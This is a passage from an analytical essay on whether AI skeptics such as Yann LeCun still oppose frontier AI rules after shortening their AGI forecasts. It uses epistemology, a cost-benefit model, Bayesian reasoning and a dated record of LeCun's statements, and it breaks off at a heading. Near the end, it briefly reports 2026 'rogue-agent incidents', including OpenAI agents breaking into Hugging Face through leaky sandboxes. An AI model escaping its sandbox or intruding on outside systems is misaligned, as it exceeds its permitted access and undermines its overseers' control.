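A critic can reject one bill without rejecting all frontier rules. Ng told Goldman that there were sensible proposals for AI regulation but that SB 1047 was not one of them, which leaves open what frontier rules, if any, he would accept. His example of a good rule was a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, which regulates a use of AI rather than the model itself. If a critic with that preference backs a deepfake law in 2026, that does not mean they have softened towards frontier rules.

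Others object to states, rather than the federal government, making the rules. OpenAI argued in 2024 that SB 1047 dealt with national security matters better left to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said on the December panel that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. These arguments can be tested now that federal bills exist. Someone who opposed state rules only because they were state rules should accept similar federal ones. If they find a new objection to each federal bill, the level of government was probably not their main concern. Signing the September 2026 accord with President Trump doesn't pass this test, since AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that it is voluntary.

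Calling a rule premature counts as using the timeline argument only if the speaker says the rule is too early because AGI is far off. Representative Zoe Lofgren called SB 1047's requirements premature because the science of AI safety was underdeveloped. That objection belongs with the timeline argument's third premise, and she could hold it even if she expected AGI in 2030.

Opposition can also come from people who want stricter rules. thezvi was reluctant to accept the July FRONTIER Act partly because it would permanently block state laws. Supporters of that bill's federal standard may dislike the November revision for the opposite reason. A list of "opponents of the FRONTIER Act" could easily include both groups.

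Silence is even weaker evidence of unchanged opposition. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that praised the FRONTIER Act, and Schruers's trade group was not among them. The group may oppose the bill, or it may be waiting for the final text. Similarly, a skeptic who attacked SB 1047 and has said nothing about frontier rules since may or may not still oppose them, so the entry for 2026 should be "unknown".

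A restated objection is better evidence of unchanged opposition than silence, but it may not fit the new bill. thezvi describes an early critic of the FRONTIER Act who conceded that the bill would not kill open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but called it awful because a regulator could move the thresholds. Opponents of SB 1047 made the same complaint in 2024. Yet the summary of the July bill mentions only a power to raise the thresholds, which would free developers from the rules. The critic is still opposed, but may have reused the old complaint without checking it against the new bill.

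### The moving baseline

Suppose we rank AI rules by strictness: 0 for none, 1 for transparency, 2 for compliance audits, 3 for SB 1047's duty of care, 4 for federal emergency powers, 5 for licences and 6 for a pause. Each person's limit is the strictest rule they would accept. Someone who rejected SB 1047 in 2024 had a limit of 2 or lower then, and if they reject a pause in 2026, their limit is now 5 or lower. They might have moved from 0 to 5, a very large change of mind, and journalists would still write that they "remain opposed to AI regulation".

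A later refusal is much more informative if the rule is milder. A skeptic who rejects even transparency laws after shortening their forecast has a limit of 0, so they cannot have become more open to frontier rules, whatever they thought in 2024. Accepting SB 53 after fighting SB 1047 shows less than people tend to assume, because it fits a limit of 1 or 2 at both dates and need not mean any change of mind. OpenAI's later change of position on SB 53 also raises the question of whether its view of frontier rules changed.

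The numbering is a simplification. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 1047 in some ways and looser in others, and some people accept a federal rule that they would reject from a state. A person may also fight a mild rule because they expect it to lead to a strict one. For example, Transformer reports that the policy writer Dean Ball called Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model testing a mistake because he thought it prepared the ground for licensing.

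The best evidence would be a skeptic's answer to "Would you support SB 1047 today?", because the bill's text is fixed and any change in the answer would have to come from the person or the evidence. Without that answer, a skeptic's opposition counts as unchanged if dated records show them rejecting a rule both before and after their forecast moved, the later rule is no stricter than the earlier one, and they don't object that the rule is too weak or comes from the wrong level of government. If the later rule is stricter, the records show only that the skeptic has not accepted that rule.

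| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What opposing it shows | What opposing it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency laws (SB 53, RAISE Act) | SB 53 in force; RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The person rejects even publication and reporting duties, at least from a state | That they would reject the same duties in a federal law |
| Compliance audits (SB 315) | Passed in Illinois in 2026 | They reject outside checks on a company's own promises | That they object to publishing safety plans |
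| Duty of care and liability (SB 1047) | Vetoed in 2024 | They rejected legal responsibility for preventing critical harms, or some other part of this bill | That they reject all frontier rules, or that AGI's distance was their reason |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced; in committee when last reported, in September | They reject federal oversight or the block on state laws | Which of the two they reject, unless they say so |
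| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Summary published; full text not out by 29 November | They reject the federal minimum or the survival of stronger state laws | That they opposed the July version |
| Licensing (National AI Charter Act) | Framework only | They reject a need for permission to operate | Their view of audits or liability |
| Pauses and treaties | Proposals only | They reject a halt, or limits that bind other countries too | That they still oppose SB 1047 or anything milder |

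## How to tell whether a premise carries a conclusion

Suppose dated records show that a skeptic brought their AGI forecast forward by ten years and still opposes SB 1047. The timeline may never have mattered to their position, but the records don't establish that. People usually hold a policy view for several reasons, and they can keep it after losing one that did support it.

A premise carries a conclusion if changing that premise alone would change the conclusion. A premise contributes if the person would be less confident without it but would still hold the conclusion. A premise is merely stated if the person cites it but would be just as confident without it. Citing such a premise need not be dishonest. Someone may repeat "AGI is decades away" because it is short and easy to defend in an interview, without having asked what they would think if it were false.

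### What a belief rests on

The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. Philosophers disagree about what this link consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes causal accounts, on which the reason has to produce or sustain the belief, and doxastic accounts, on which it can be enough that the person thinks the reason is a good one. Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) also describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason, and an account based on what the person would say to defend the belief if asked.

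An interview nearly settles the matter on that last account, because it shows what a skeptic says in defence of a view. Carrying is closest to the dispositional account. An interview can't settle as easily whether a premise carries a conclusion, because that depends on what the skeptic would do if the premise failed. The dispositional account is a little looser than carrying, because a person who loses a contributing premise may revise a belief by becoming less sure of it without giving it up.

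Overdetermination makes the test harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a table with four corner legs and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle leg could hold it up alone. If someone saws off the middle leg and the table stays up, that doesn't show the leg was fake. Likewise, a skeptic may have sincerely believed both that AGI was far off and that a rule would do more harm than good at any date. Either belief was enough to make them reject the rule, so neither carried the rejection.

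A person can also replace one reason for a belief with another. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone thinks Pablo Neruda was a great poet because all great poets are revolutionaries and Neruda was one. Later they notice that this inference is invalid, but they have also come to believe that everyone who wins the Nobel Prize in literature is a great poet, and Neruda won it. They still think he was a great poet, but for a different reason. The first argument may well have carried the belief until they rejected it. The belief's survival doesn't show otherwise, because the person gained a new reason as well as losing the old one, and the test for carrying requires everything else to stay the same.

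People can also understand a good argument without relying on it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client, the evidence shows, committed seven murders, and whom everyone blames for an eighth. A card reading convinces the lawyer that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then works out a complicated argument from the evidence that proves this, and sees that it is correct. But the case is so grisly, and he so badly wants the killer of all eight to have been found, that the argument alone would never have persuaded him. Lehrer thought the argument could still let the lawyer know his client was innocent of the eighth murder. Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, disagreed because the lawyer's belief rested only on the cards.

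A jury can judge a lawyer's argument without knowing what convinced the lawyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts. If a skeptic's opposition to frontier rules never depended on their AGI timeline, we learn something about their motivating reasons. Whether a distant AGI is a good reason to delay the rules is a separate question, and someone who opposed them for another reason could still have been right about it.

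### A model of the decision

Whether the timeline carries a person's view depends on what else they believe. Suppose that a person favours a rule if

p·d·r·L > C

where p is the chance of AGI within the period the rule covers, d is the chance of catastrophe given AGI, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, L is the loss in a catastrophe and C is the cost of the rule. The left side is the loss that the rule can be expected to prevent. L and C can be in any unit, provided it is the same one.

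Let d = 0.1, r = 0.2, L = 1000 and C = 5, all invented figures. A skeptic who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in the period (p = 0.05) gets a left side of 1, which is less than C, and rejects the rule. If they raise p to 0.4, the left side is 8, and they should accept it. The verdict changes when p passes C/(d·r·L), which is 5/20, or 0.25.

| Invented skeptic | Left side at p = 0.05 | Left side at p = 0.4 | Cost C | Value of p above which they accept the rule | Role of the timeline |
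|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks AGI dangerous and the rule cheap (d = 0.1) | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0.25 | Carries |
| Thinks AGI nearly harmless (d = 0.001) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 5 | None | Close to merely stated |
| Thinks the rule fairly costly (d = 0.1) | 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 | Contributes, and would carry if p rose further |
| Thinks the rule very costly (d = 0.1) | 1 | 8 | 20 | None | Contributes |

Like the five-legged table, the position of the skeptic in the last row has more support than it needs. At p = 0.05, they can truthfully say that AGI is too far away for the rule to be worthwhile, since anyone who shared their date would reject it even at a cost of 5. They can also truthfully say that the rule costs too much, because even certainty about AGI would only raise the benefit to 20, equal to the cost. When p rises to 0.4, the first argument fails but the second still holds. This person sincerely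 cited the timeline and then revised it, and they are right to keep their conclusion. They should be less confident in it, because the gap between cost and benefit has narrowed from 19 to 12.

Forecasters rarely state p. They give a median, and a change in the median can make less difference to p than it seems. Suppose a rule lasts five years and AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. Then p is about 8% if the median is 40 years away, 16% if it is 20 years away, and 29% if it is 10 years away. The skeptic in the first row would need a median about 12 years away to reach 0.25. If that skeptic's median moved from 2066 to 2046, the wait would be halved, but they should still reject the rule. A 20-year rule would be much more likely to be in force when AGI arrives, though it would probably cost more.

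The threshold also depends on the rule. If a transparency law removed only 5% of the risk, at a cost of 0.5, the first skeptic would accept it once p passed 0.1. If their p rose from 0.05 to 0.2, they should accept the transparency law but still reject the costlier rule. The timeline can therefore carry a person's opposition to one frontier rule and only contribute to their opposition to another, which is one more reason to record which rule they rejected.

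The model leaves out catastrophes caused by systems short of AGI, which the timeline argument's second premise rules out. If s is the chance of one within the period, the left side becomes (p·d + s)·r·L. With s = 0.03 and the other figures as in the first row, it comes to at least 6, even if AGI is impossible, so the person favours the rule at any date. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025, is a similar case. Three forecasters behind *AI 2027* wrote it with Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. The forecasters' medians for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon. Both groups still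 said that developers should have to be transparent about their safety measures and that independent auditors should evaluate frontier models. Since they agreed on this despite their different dates, the date probably carries neither group's view on those rules. This is weaker evidence than one person changing one belief, because the groups also disagree about much else.

The model changes only the probability that AGI arrives soon, but new evidence rarely affects just one estimate. A researcher who expects AGI sooner because of a design they think is easy to control now considers AGI both more likely to arrive soon and less dangerous, and the two changes could cancel out.

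### What an unchanged view is evidence for

Take a skeptic at random from everyone who has shortened their forecast. Suppose an observer thinks it as likely as not that the timeline carried this person's opposition to frontier rules. If it did, the observer puts the chance that they have not changed their policy view at 0.4, since even a person who relied on the timeline may not have moved far enough or may not have got round to reconsidering. If it did not, the observer puts that chance at 0.9, because some people change their minds for unrelated reasons. On learning that the person still opposes the rules, the observer should put the probability that the timeline did not carry the view at

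0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 69%

This is a modest update, and its size depends mostly on the 0.4. If the person changed their forecast only last month, the chance of no policy change might be 0.8 even if the timeline carried the view, and the result would be 53%. If the new forecast is far earlier than the one that should lead them to accept the rule, and they have had years to think about it, 0.1 might be fairer, and the result would be 90%.

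The calculation also requires the observer to pick the skeptic before looking at their policy view. This matters most when the question is about skeptics in general. Suppose one hypothesis is that skeptics' opposition usually depended on their timeline, so that each one who shortened it has a 0.4 chance of still opposing the rules. The other is that it rarely did, so that the chance is 0.9. If ten skeptics drawn at random from those who shortened their timelines all still opposed the rules, that result would favour the second hypothesis by (0.9/0.4)¹⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1.

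Now suppose the observer collects the ten by searching for people who shortened their forecasts and still oppose frontier rules. Among a hundred people who shortened their forecasts, about 40 would still be opposed on the first hypothesis and about 90 on the second. The search is therefore practically certain to find ten names, or even thirty, on both hypotheses. The ratio between the two probabilities is 1, so an observer who started at 50% should stay there.

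The 69% can still hold for a particular person on the list. If the views of 50 of the hundred depended on their timelines, about 20 of those 50 would still be opposed, as would 45 of the other 50. So 45 of the 65 people still opposed, or 69%, would hold views that did not depend on their timelines. But the starting figure of 50 has to come from outside the list, because a list of people who did not change their views doesn't show how many did.

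The remedy is to first list everyone who shortened their forecast, and only then look up their policy views. If a share s of them based their opposition on their timeline, the proportion still opposed should be about 0.9 − 0.5s. If 14 of 20 were still opposed, the estimate of s would be 0.4. Looking up policy views is slow and many entries will be "unknown", but even one skeptic who changed their policy view is worth finding. On the figures used here, that person is 6 to 1 evidence against the second hypothesis, which outweighs the evidence from two people who did not change.

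A list can also be unintentionally lopsided. If a skeptic who stays opposed is five times as likely to be noticed as one who comes to support the rules, finding one who stayed opposed raises the observer's estimate from 50% to only 56%. If journalists instead prefer skeptics who changed their minds, and notice them five times as often, the same find raises the estimate to 85%. It isn't obvious which of these describes the coverage of AI skeptics.

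### Why a skeptic might stay opposed

The explanation most favourable to the skeptic is that their opposition rests on another premise, perhaps that AGI will be safe or that rules will make matters worse. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct the arguments about AI risk that guests made in 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. Ten of the optimistic arguments about existential risk, each from a different speaker, included the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six included the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. Timelines are therefore part of the optimists' case about risk, but the same people may argue differently about rules.

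The same study gives a reason to expect people to talk prominently about dates, whatever part dates play in their thinking. Speakers stated 95% of the forecasts in their reconstructed arguments but left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated. C includes a value judgment about how much it matters to leave developers free, so a skeptic whose view depends on C may mention mainly p. The exact shares are uncertain because the models inferred the unstated premises, and Koçak and colleagues warn that what people say may not match their private reasoning.

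Koçak and colleagues also ran a similar test, using models to identify which of two speakers' disagreements would disappear if the speakers settled one of the others. They found seven disagreements between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. Four depended on a fifth, whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Settling that one would have left the other two, which concerned whether people could recover from a disaster. The reconstruction of LeCun's argument that the catastrophic risks are overstated has three parallel lines of reasoning, and none includes an arrival date for AGI.

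Skeptical beliefs may also go together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of those surveyed, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and these experts tended to hold other skeptical beliefs as well. If most people with a low p also have a low d, then many of them are in the second row of the table, where changing the date makes little difference. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

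A second explanation is that the new date is still too far off. This is easy to check in the model but hard to check for a real skeptic, because nobody publishes their values of d, r, L and C. The explanation becomes less plausible as the date gets closer. A skeptic who moves from 2060 to 2045 can easily still be below the threshold, but one who moves to 2029 needs another reason to think a rule covering the next five years is premature.

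A third explanation is that too little time has passed. Someone who shortened their forecast because of METR's November report on Anthropic may not have had an occasion to think again about rules. Checking the same person's views in a year or two, after they have had to take a position on a particular bill, would test this. If time was the explanation, some of the skeptics should have changed their minds about rules by then.

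Critics of the industry are likely to offer commercial interest as the first explanation, and there is some evidence for it. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic about AI. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but slightly less that AGI was too far away to worry about (2.93 against 3.18). We would expect this if the timeline were not their main reason for being relaxed, but fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so both gaps could be due to chance. Neither study can separate the effect of money from that of knowledge, or from the likelihood that people who are relaxed about AI are more willing to take a job building it.

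Self-interest could lead someone to forecast AGI sooner and still oppose frontier rules, without any argument connecting the two. The founder of an AI company can attract investors by saying that AGI is close and save money by opposing rules. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Jessie, whose brain lesion causes her to have groundless beliefs. The lesion is a reason why she has them, but it isn't her reason for believing anything. A salary can work in the same way, and the person may never notice. One could test for this by looking at what people say after they leave the company or sell their shares, and at whether disinterested people with the same forecasts and the same estimate of the danger reach the same view. One could also check whether the skeptic opposes a rule that would burden only their competitors, as someone who opposes all frontier rules on principle should.

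Ideology is harder to separate from reasoning, because it can be a legitimate part of an argument. A libertarian who thinks that any restriction on what people may build is a serious wrong has a high C, and is in the last row of the table. That isn't evasive, as long as they say so. But a person may instead have decided on the conclusion first and then defended it with whatever premise was available. Psychologists who study this sort of rigidity usually measure how little people revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Bowes (2025) defined it this way in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, which covers two American studies of political ideology with 6,181 participants. Skeptics who shortened their forecasts fit the definition badly, since they revised a belief when the evidence changed. If they are rigid, it is only about the policy, and one would have to look for that in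 how they replace one argument with another.

Someone who stops arguing that AGI is far off and starts arguing that frontier AI rules would protect large firms may have learned something in between, or may have had both reasons all along. Their earlier statements can help show whether the second argument supports their conclusion. If they were already making it in 2023, it was probably one of their reasons for opposing the rules. If it first appeared in the month they gave up the old forecast, and another new argument appears when somebody answers it, they probably reached their conclusion before finding the arguments.

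### Naming the condition in advance

The most direct test is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. The LessWrong post *Double Crux* proposed a technique in which each side looks for its crux, the belief that would change its conclusion if it proved false. The Forecasting Research Institute used a more formal version with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

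The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published code and data for that study, contains each participant's estimates of the risk if a particular question turns out one way or the other. If the two estimates are the same, the question has no value of information for that person and cannot be a crux. The same method would work for frontier rules. A skeptic could state how likely they would be to support SB 1047 if AGI arrived by 2035, and how likely if it did not. Answers of 60% and 5% would mean that the timeline matters a great deal to them, while 5% for both would mean that it does not, even if they mention it often.

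An earlier AGI date alone would also close little of the gap between the two groups' estimates. The worried group's 20% is about 167 times the skeptics' 0.12%. A skeptic who went from thinking AGI 40% likely by 2100 to being certain of it would multiply their estimate by 2.5. Differences in d would have to account for the rest, which is nearly all of the gap.

Skeptics do sometimes say what would change their minds. In the Asterisk article, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful. They have also written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself in a sustained way. According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly change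 his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could still disagree about whether the agents of 2026 are "fairly general-purpose", but he did state the condition in advance.

Meeting those conditions would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had misjudged the technology, but none of the conditions is about a law, so it would still be unclear which stricter rules they would accept. To test whether someone's opposition depends on their timeline, the condition has to name a rule as well as a date, such as "if I come to think AGI is more likely than not by 2035, I will support a duty of care like the one in SB 1047". A skeptic who says that, later makes that forecast, and still opposes the duty owes an explanation that someone who only ever called such rules "premature" does not.

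## Yann LeCun: earlier dates, same conclusion

Yann LeCun looks like the clearest case of a skeptic who brought his forecast forward and still opposed frontier rules. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, and he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He gives many interviews, so readers can compare his forecasts with his policy statements for most of the time since GPT-4. His opposition to frontier rules is easy to document, but the earlier date is harder to pin down than people assume.

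LeCun made most of these statements while he worked for Meta. He spent twelve years there, seven of them as chief AI scientist, according to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026). In July 2025 he said that nobody reported to him and that he didn't build products, but that he had argued inside the company for releasing its Llama models openly. He left around the end of 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to build AI that models the physical world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Both jobs gave him a stake in the argument, since Meta gave away models that some proposed rules might have restricted, and AMI's investors are betting that he is right that language models will fall short.

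### The forecasts

The earliest dated forecast found from LeCun comes from a Meta press event in Paris in June 2023; none from 2022 has turned up. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he said there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, but that it would not happen for many years. At some later point, while still at Meta, he said that AGI was "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to The Decoder's *LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. He expected dog-like or cat-like intelligence to come first.

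*Meta's AI chief says world models are key to 'human-level AI'* (2024) reports that in October 2024 LeCun thought AI might reach human level in a decade or so, by a route other than today's language models. Late that year he said his view was not very different from those of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Google DeepMind's, Demis Hassabis. Altman had just written of "a few thousand days". If that means two or three thousand, it runs from early 2030 to late 2032, while LeCun's decade ends in 2034. These forecasts are close together compared with the old claim that there was no sign of AGI in the next 30 years. But LeCun gave no date when he briefed the UN Security Council that December, saying that AI would surpass human abilities "at some point in the future", according to the UN record.

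In a July 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, LeCun said that machines able to match or surpass people in pretty much all domains might arrive "possibly within the next decade" (transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). The shortest time he could imagine was "no less than five years", but that was the time until researchers were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence. He said it could take ten years and would probably take longer, because there are always obstacles that nobody has seen yet. People often quote this forecast as "five to ten years". Digital Watch's own summary also gives it as human-level AI within 5–10 years, which would lead anyone who read only the summary to take five years as an early date for arrival.

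His 2026 statements seem to point to later dates. In New Delhi in February, an interviewer asked whether humanity would create the smartest mind it had ever known within our lifetime. "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine," he answered, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). LeCun is in his sixties, so this allows for the mid-2040s or beyond, though a mind that beats every human is a higher bar than one that matches most of them. At Brown in April, he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path. In September, at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, he said he expected an intelligence superior to ours to emerge eventually, but not in the next three years, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

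His definition has stayed fairly steady. In October 2024 he told a Columbia audience that he hated the term AGI because human intelligence is highly specialised (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). By December 2025 he was dismissing the idea of general intelligence altogether, and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). But what he calls human-level AI is close to what most people mean by AGI, so his dates can still be compared despite the dispute over the word.

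Did the forecast shorten? "Many years", said in 2023, can fairly mean ten, which gives 2033. "A decade or so", said in late 2024, gives about 2034. By the rule that a new date must come before every fair reading of the old phrase, this is not a shortening. The later statements don't help either:

- In July 2025 the best case for being "on a good path" was five years away, and in April 2026 it was still five years away. The predicted date had slipped by the nine months between the two remarks.
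- If he ruled out AGI for five years in, say, early 2024, that covered the period to early 2029. Ruling out superior intelligence for three years in September 2026 covers the period to September 2029. Both are minimum waits, and the second ends slightly later than the first.

In late 2024, LeCun began giving numerical estimates that made AGI sound close. He may well have shortened his private estimate then too, but his public statements are not enough to confirm it. Since then, the gap between him and his peers has grown. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis told a Davos audience in January that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. In the spring, according to The Decoder, Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years.

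### Why language models do not count

With every date, LeCun added that language models will not lead to human-level AI. In early 2025 he told AFP that nobody would reach it "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), Fortune (2025) reports. In December he said on *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck that the plan of training language models on more data and refining them with reinforcement learning was "just never going to work". At Sciences Po, after GPT-6 Astra and the summer's incidents, he still said that language models were not a viable path.

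LeCun told Thompson that language models lack four things that intelligence needs: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He attributes much of this to two features of their design.

One of LeCun's objections to language models is that they spend the same amount of computation on each token (roughly a word) they write, so they put as much work into an easy yes-or-no question as a hard one. He thinks a human-level system would have to search for its answer, imagining one scenario after another for as long as the problem requires. Reasoning models partly address this by writing out more steps, and so using more computation, when a question is hard. LeCun allowed for something like this when he said that people do such thinking without writing it down, except in mathematics and perhaps coding. Reasoning models have improved most in those subjects.

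The other is the training data. LeCun says a four-year-old has taken in as much information through vision as the largest models take in from all the public text on the internet. One way to learn from video is to train a network to predict what happens next, which he says he has worked on for most of the past ten years. Predicting every detail fails because most details are unpredictable. For example, nobody can work out the texture of a lecture hall's carpet from a few seconds of video that doesn't show it. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns the video into an abstract representation that leaves out such details, then predicts the next representation instead of the next pixels.

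LeCun calls a good predictor of this sort a world model. It takes the current state of the world and an action, and predicts the next state. A machine could then plan by trying out actions in the model, keeping those that lead to its objective and rejecting any that would cross a guardrail. He calls such a system safe by construction, because it can only pursue its objective within its guardrails. This holds only if the model's predictions are right and someone has specified the guardrails correctly. He told Thompson that designing the guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he didn't think it infeasible.

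His dates are therefore forecasts about research that he leads or inspires. They would also be hard for LLM developers to disprove. He told Thompson that something will reach human intelligence, but that by then we won't be able to call it a language model. Developers are already adding memory and planning tools to their models, and if one of these systems reached human level, LeCun could say, perhaps correctly, that it was no longer an LLM.

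### What he has said about rules

LeCun opposed frontier rules before there were any to vote on. According to Fortune's (2023) report on the Paris event, he thought it was a terrible idea to create agencies that could license the training of very large models, an idea OpenAI and Microsoft then supported. He believed the companies wanted to quash competition from open models and smaller firms. He also said it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". He thought the fear of stumbling into an uncontrollable superintelligence was preposterous, partly because he believed humanity would not be stupid enough to deploy one without thorough testing.

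That October, according to Gizmodo, he told the Financial Times that regulating AI now was like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, and that talk of existential risk made no sense when no system could learn as well as a cat. He also warned that the rules would let the leading companies control the industry. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he attributed the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among companies that trusted nobody else to build AI safely. Later that month, he wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) adds that he called the likely result, a few companies in control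 of AI, a "catastrophe". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he calls the concentration of power in proprietary systems "a much bigger danger than everything else".

SB 1047 came up for its final votes in August 2024. That summer, LeCun asked whether it would end the Californian technology industry (quoted in Lovely 2024). He made his best-known comment on the bill in September, though people often date it to August. Hinton had just endorsed an open letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies urged the governor to sign. LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, wild overestimates of their employers' lead, and "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be", according to VentureBeat.

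This argument rests almost entirely on timelines, but the letter had warned of easier access to biological weapons and of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, neither of which requires human-level AI. About a month later, LeCun gave his estimate of a decade or so.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used AI to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he considered such studies dubious and thought the rules they encouraged were unfair to open models.

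LeCun has, if anything, grown blunter since leaving Meta. At the 2026 VivaTech fair in Paris, he said that language models spread knowledge much as the printing press did, and that anyone who blocked them as dangerous would be a "medieval obscurantist", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. At Sciences Po in September, he called efforts to restrict open models a form of market capture and said governments should regulate uses of AI, such as in medicine and transport, under existing laws.

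The headline of LeCun's 1 October interview with Fortune, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), joins two separate remarks. In the article, he has "zero concerns" about the summer's rogue-agent incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He was also not worried "at all" about extinction. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test agents. De Agostini's account of the interview adds that regulatory capture worries LeCun more than extinction does.

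In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun opposed proposals from Amodei and others to slow AI development. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity.

LeCun's opposition counts as unchanged because the rules he opposed later were no stricter than the one he opposed earlier. In 2023 he rejected licensing, one of the strictest frontier rules, and in 2024 he rejected the milder SB 1047. In September 2026 he held that governments should regulate applications and not the technology itself, which would exclude nearly every frontier rule, including mild ones. He has no known remarks on SB 53, California's transparency law, so whether he would oppose even that is a guess.

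### The jet engine

LeCun has repeatedly compared AI to jets, but not always to make the same point. In June 2023 he said that worrying about how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. People often retell this as a comparison between regulating AI and regulating jets in 1930, which is closer to what he told the Financial Times in October. In June he was explaining why nobody could yet picture a safe system.

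LeCun's choice of 1930 was unlucky, because Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January of that year and had one running in 1937. The first jet airliner, the Comet, does support his argument in one respect. It entered service in 1952 and crashed repeatedly because its pressurised cabin suffered from metal fatigue, a danger that no rule written in 1930 would have addressed. But engineers learned about it from accidents that killed dozens of people, and supporters of frontier rules fear accidents too large to learn from in that way. The United States had also been certifying aircraft and licensing pilots since the 1920s, so an authority with the power to inspect jets already existed when they arrived. Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents are closer to that general authority than to a technical standard for turbojets.

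By July 2025 LeCun was using the jet as an example of a mature technology. He told Thompson that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as your next flight was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to be tested and officially approved, and that chatbots don't because the risk from them is tiny. So he accepted government approval for dangerous products and disputed only that chatbots were dangerous. In Seoul he said that developing AI was safer than building jets if suitable safety standards were set, but he didn't say who should set them.

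According to an unconfirmed report, LeCun also said in June 2026 that a treaty on superintelligence would be like banning jet engines in 1920. If he did, he was again comparing superintelligence to something not yet invented, and the jet engine was ten years further off in 1920 than in the 1930 version of the analogy.

### Did his reasons change?

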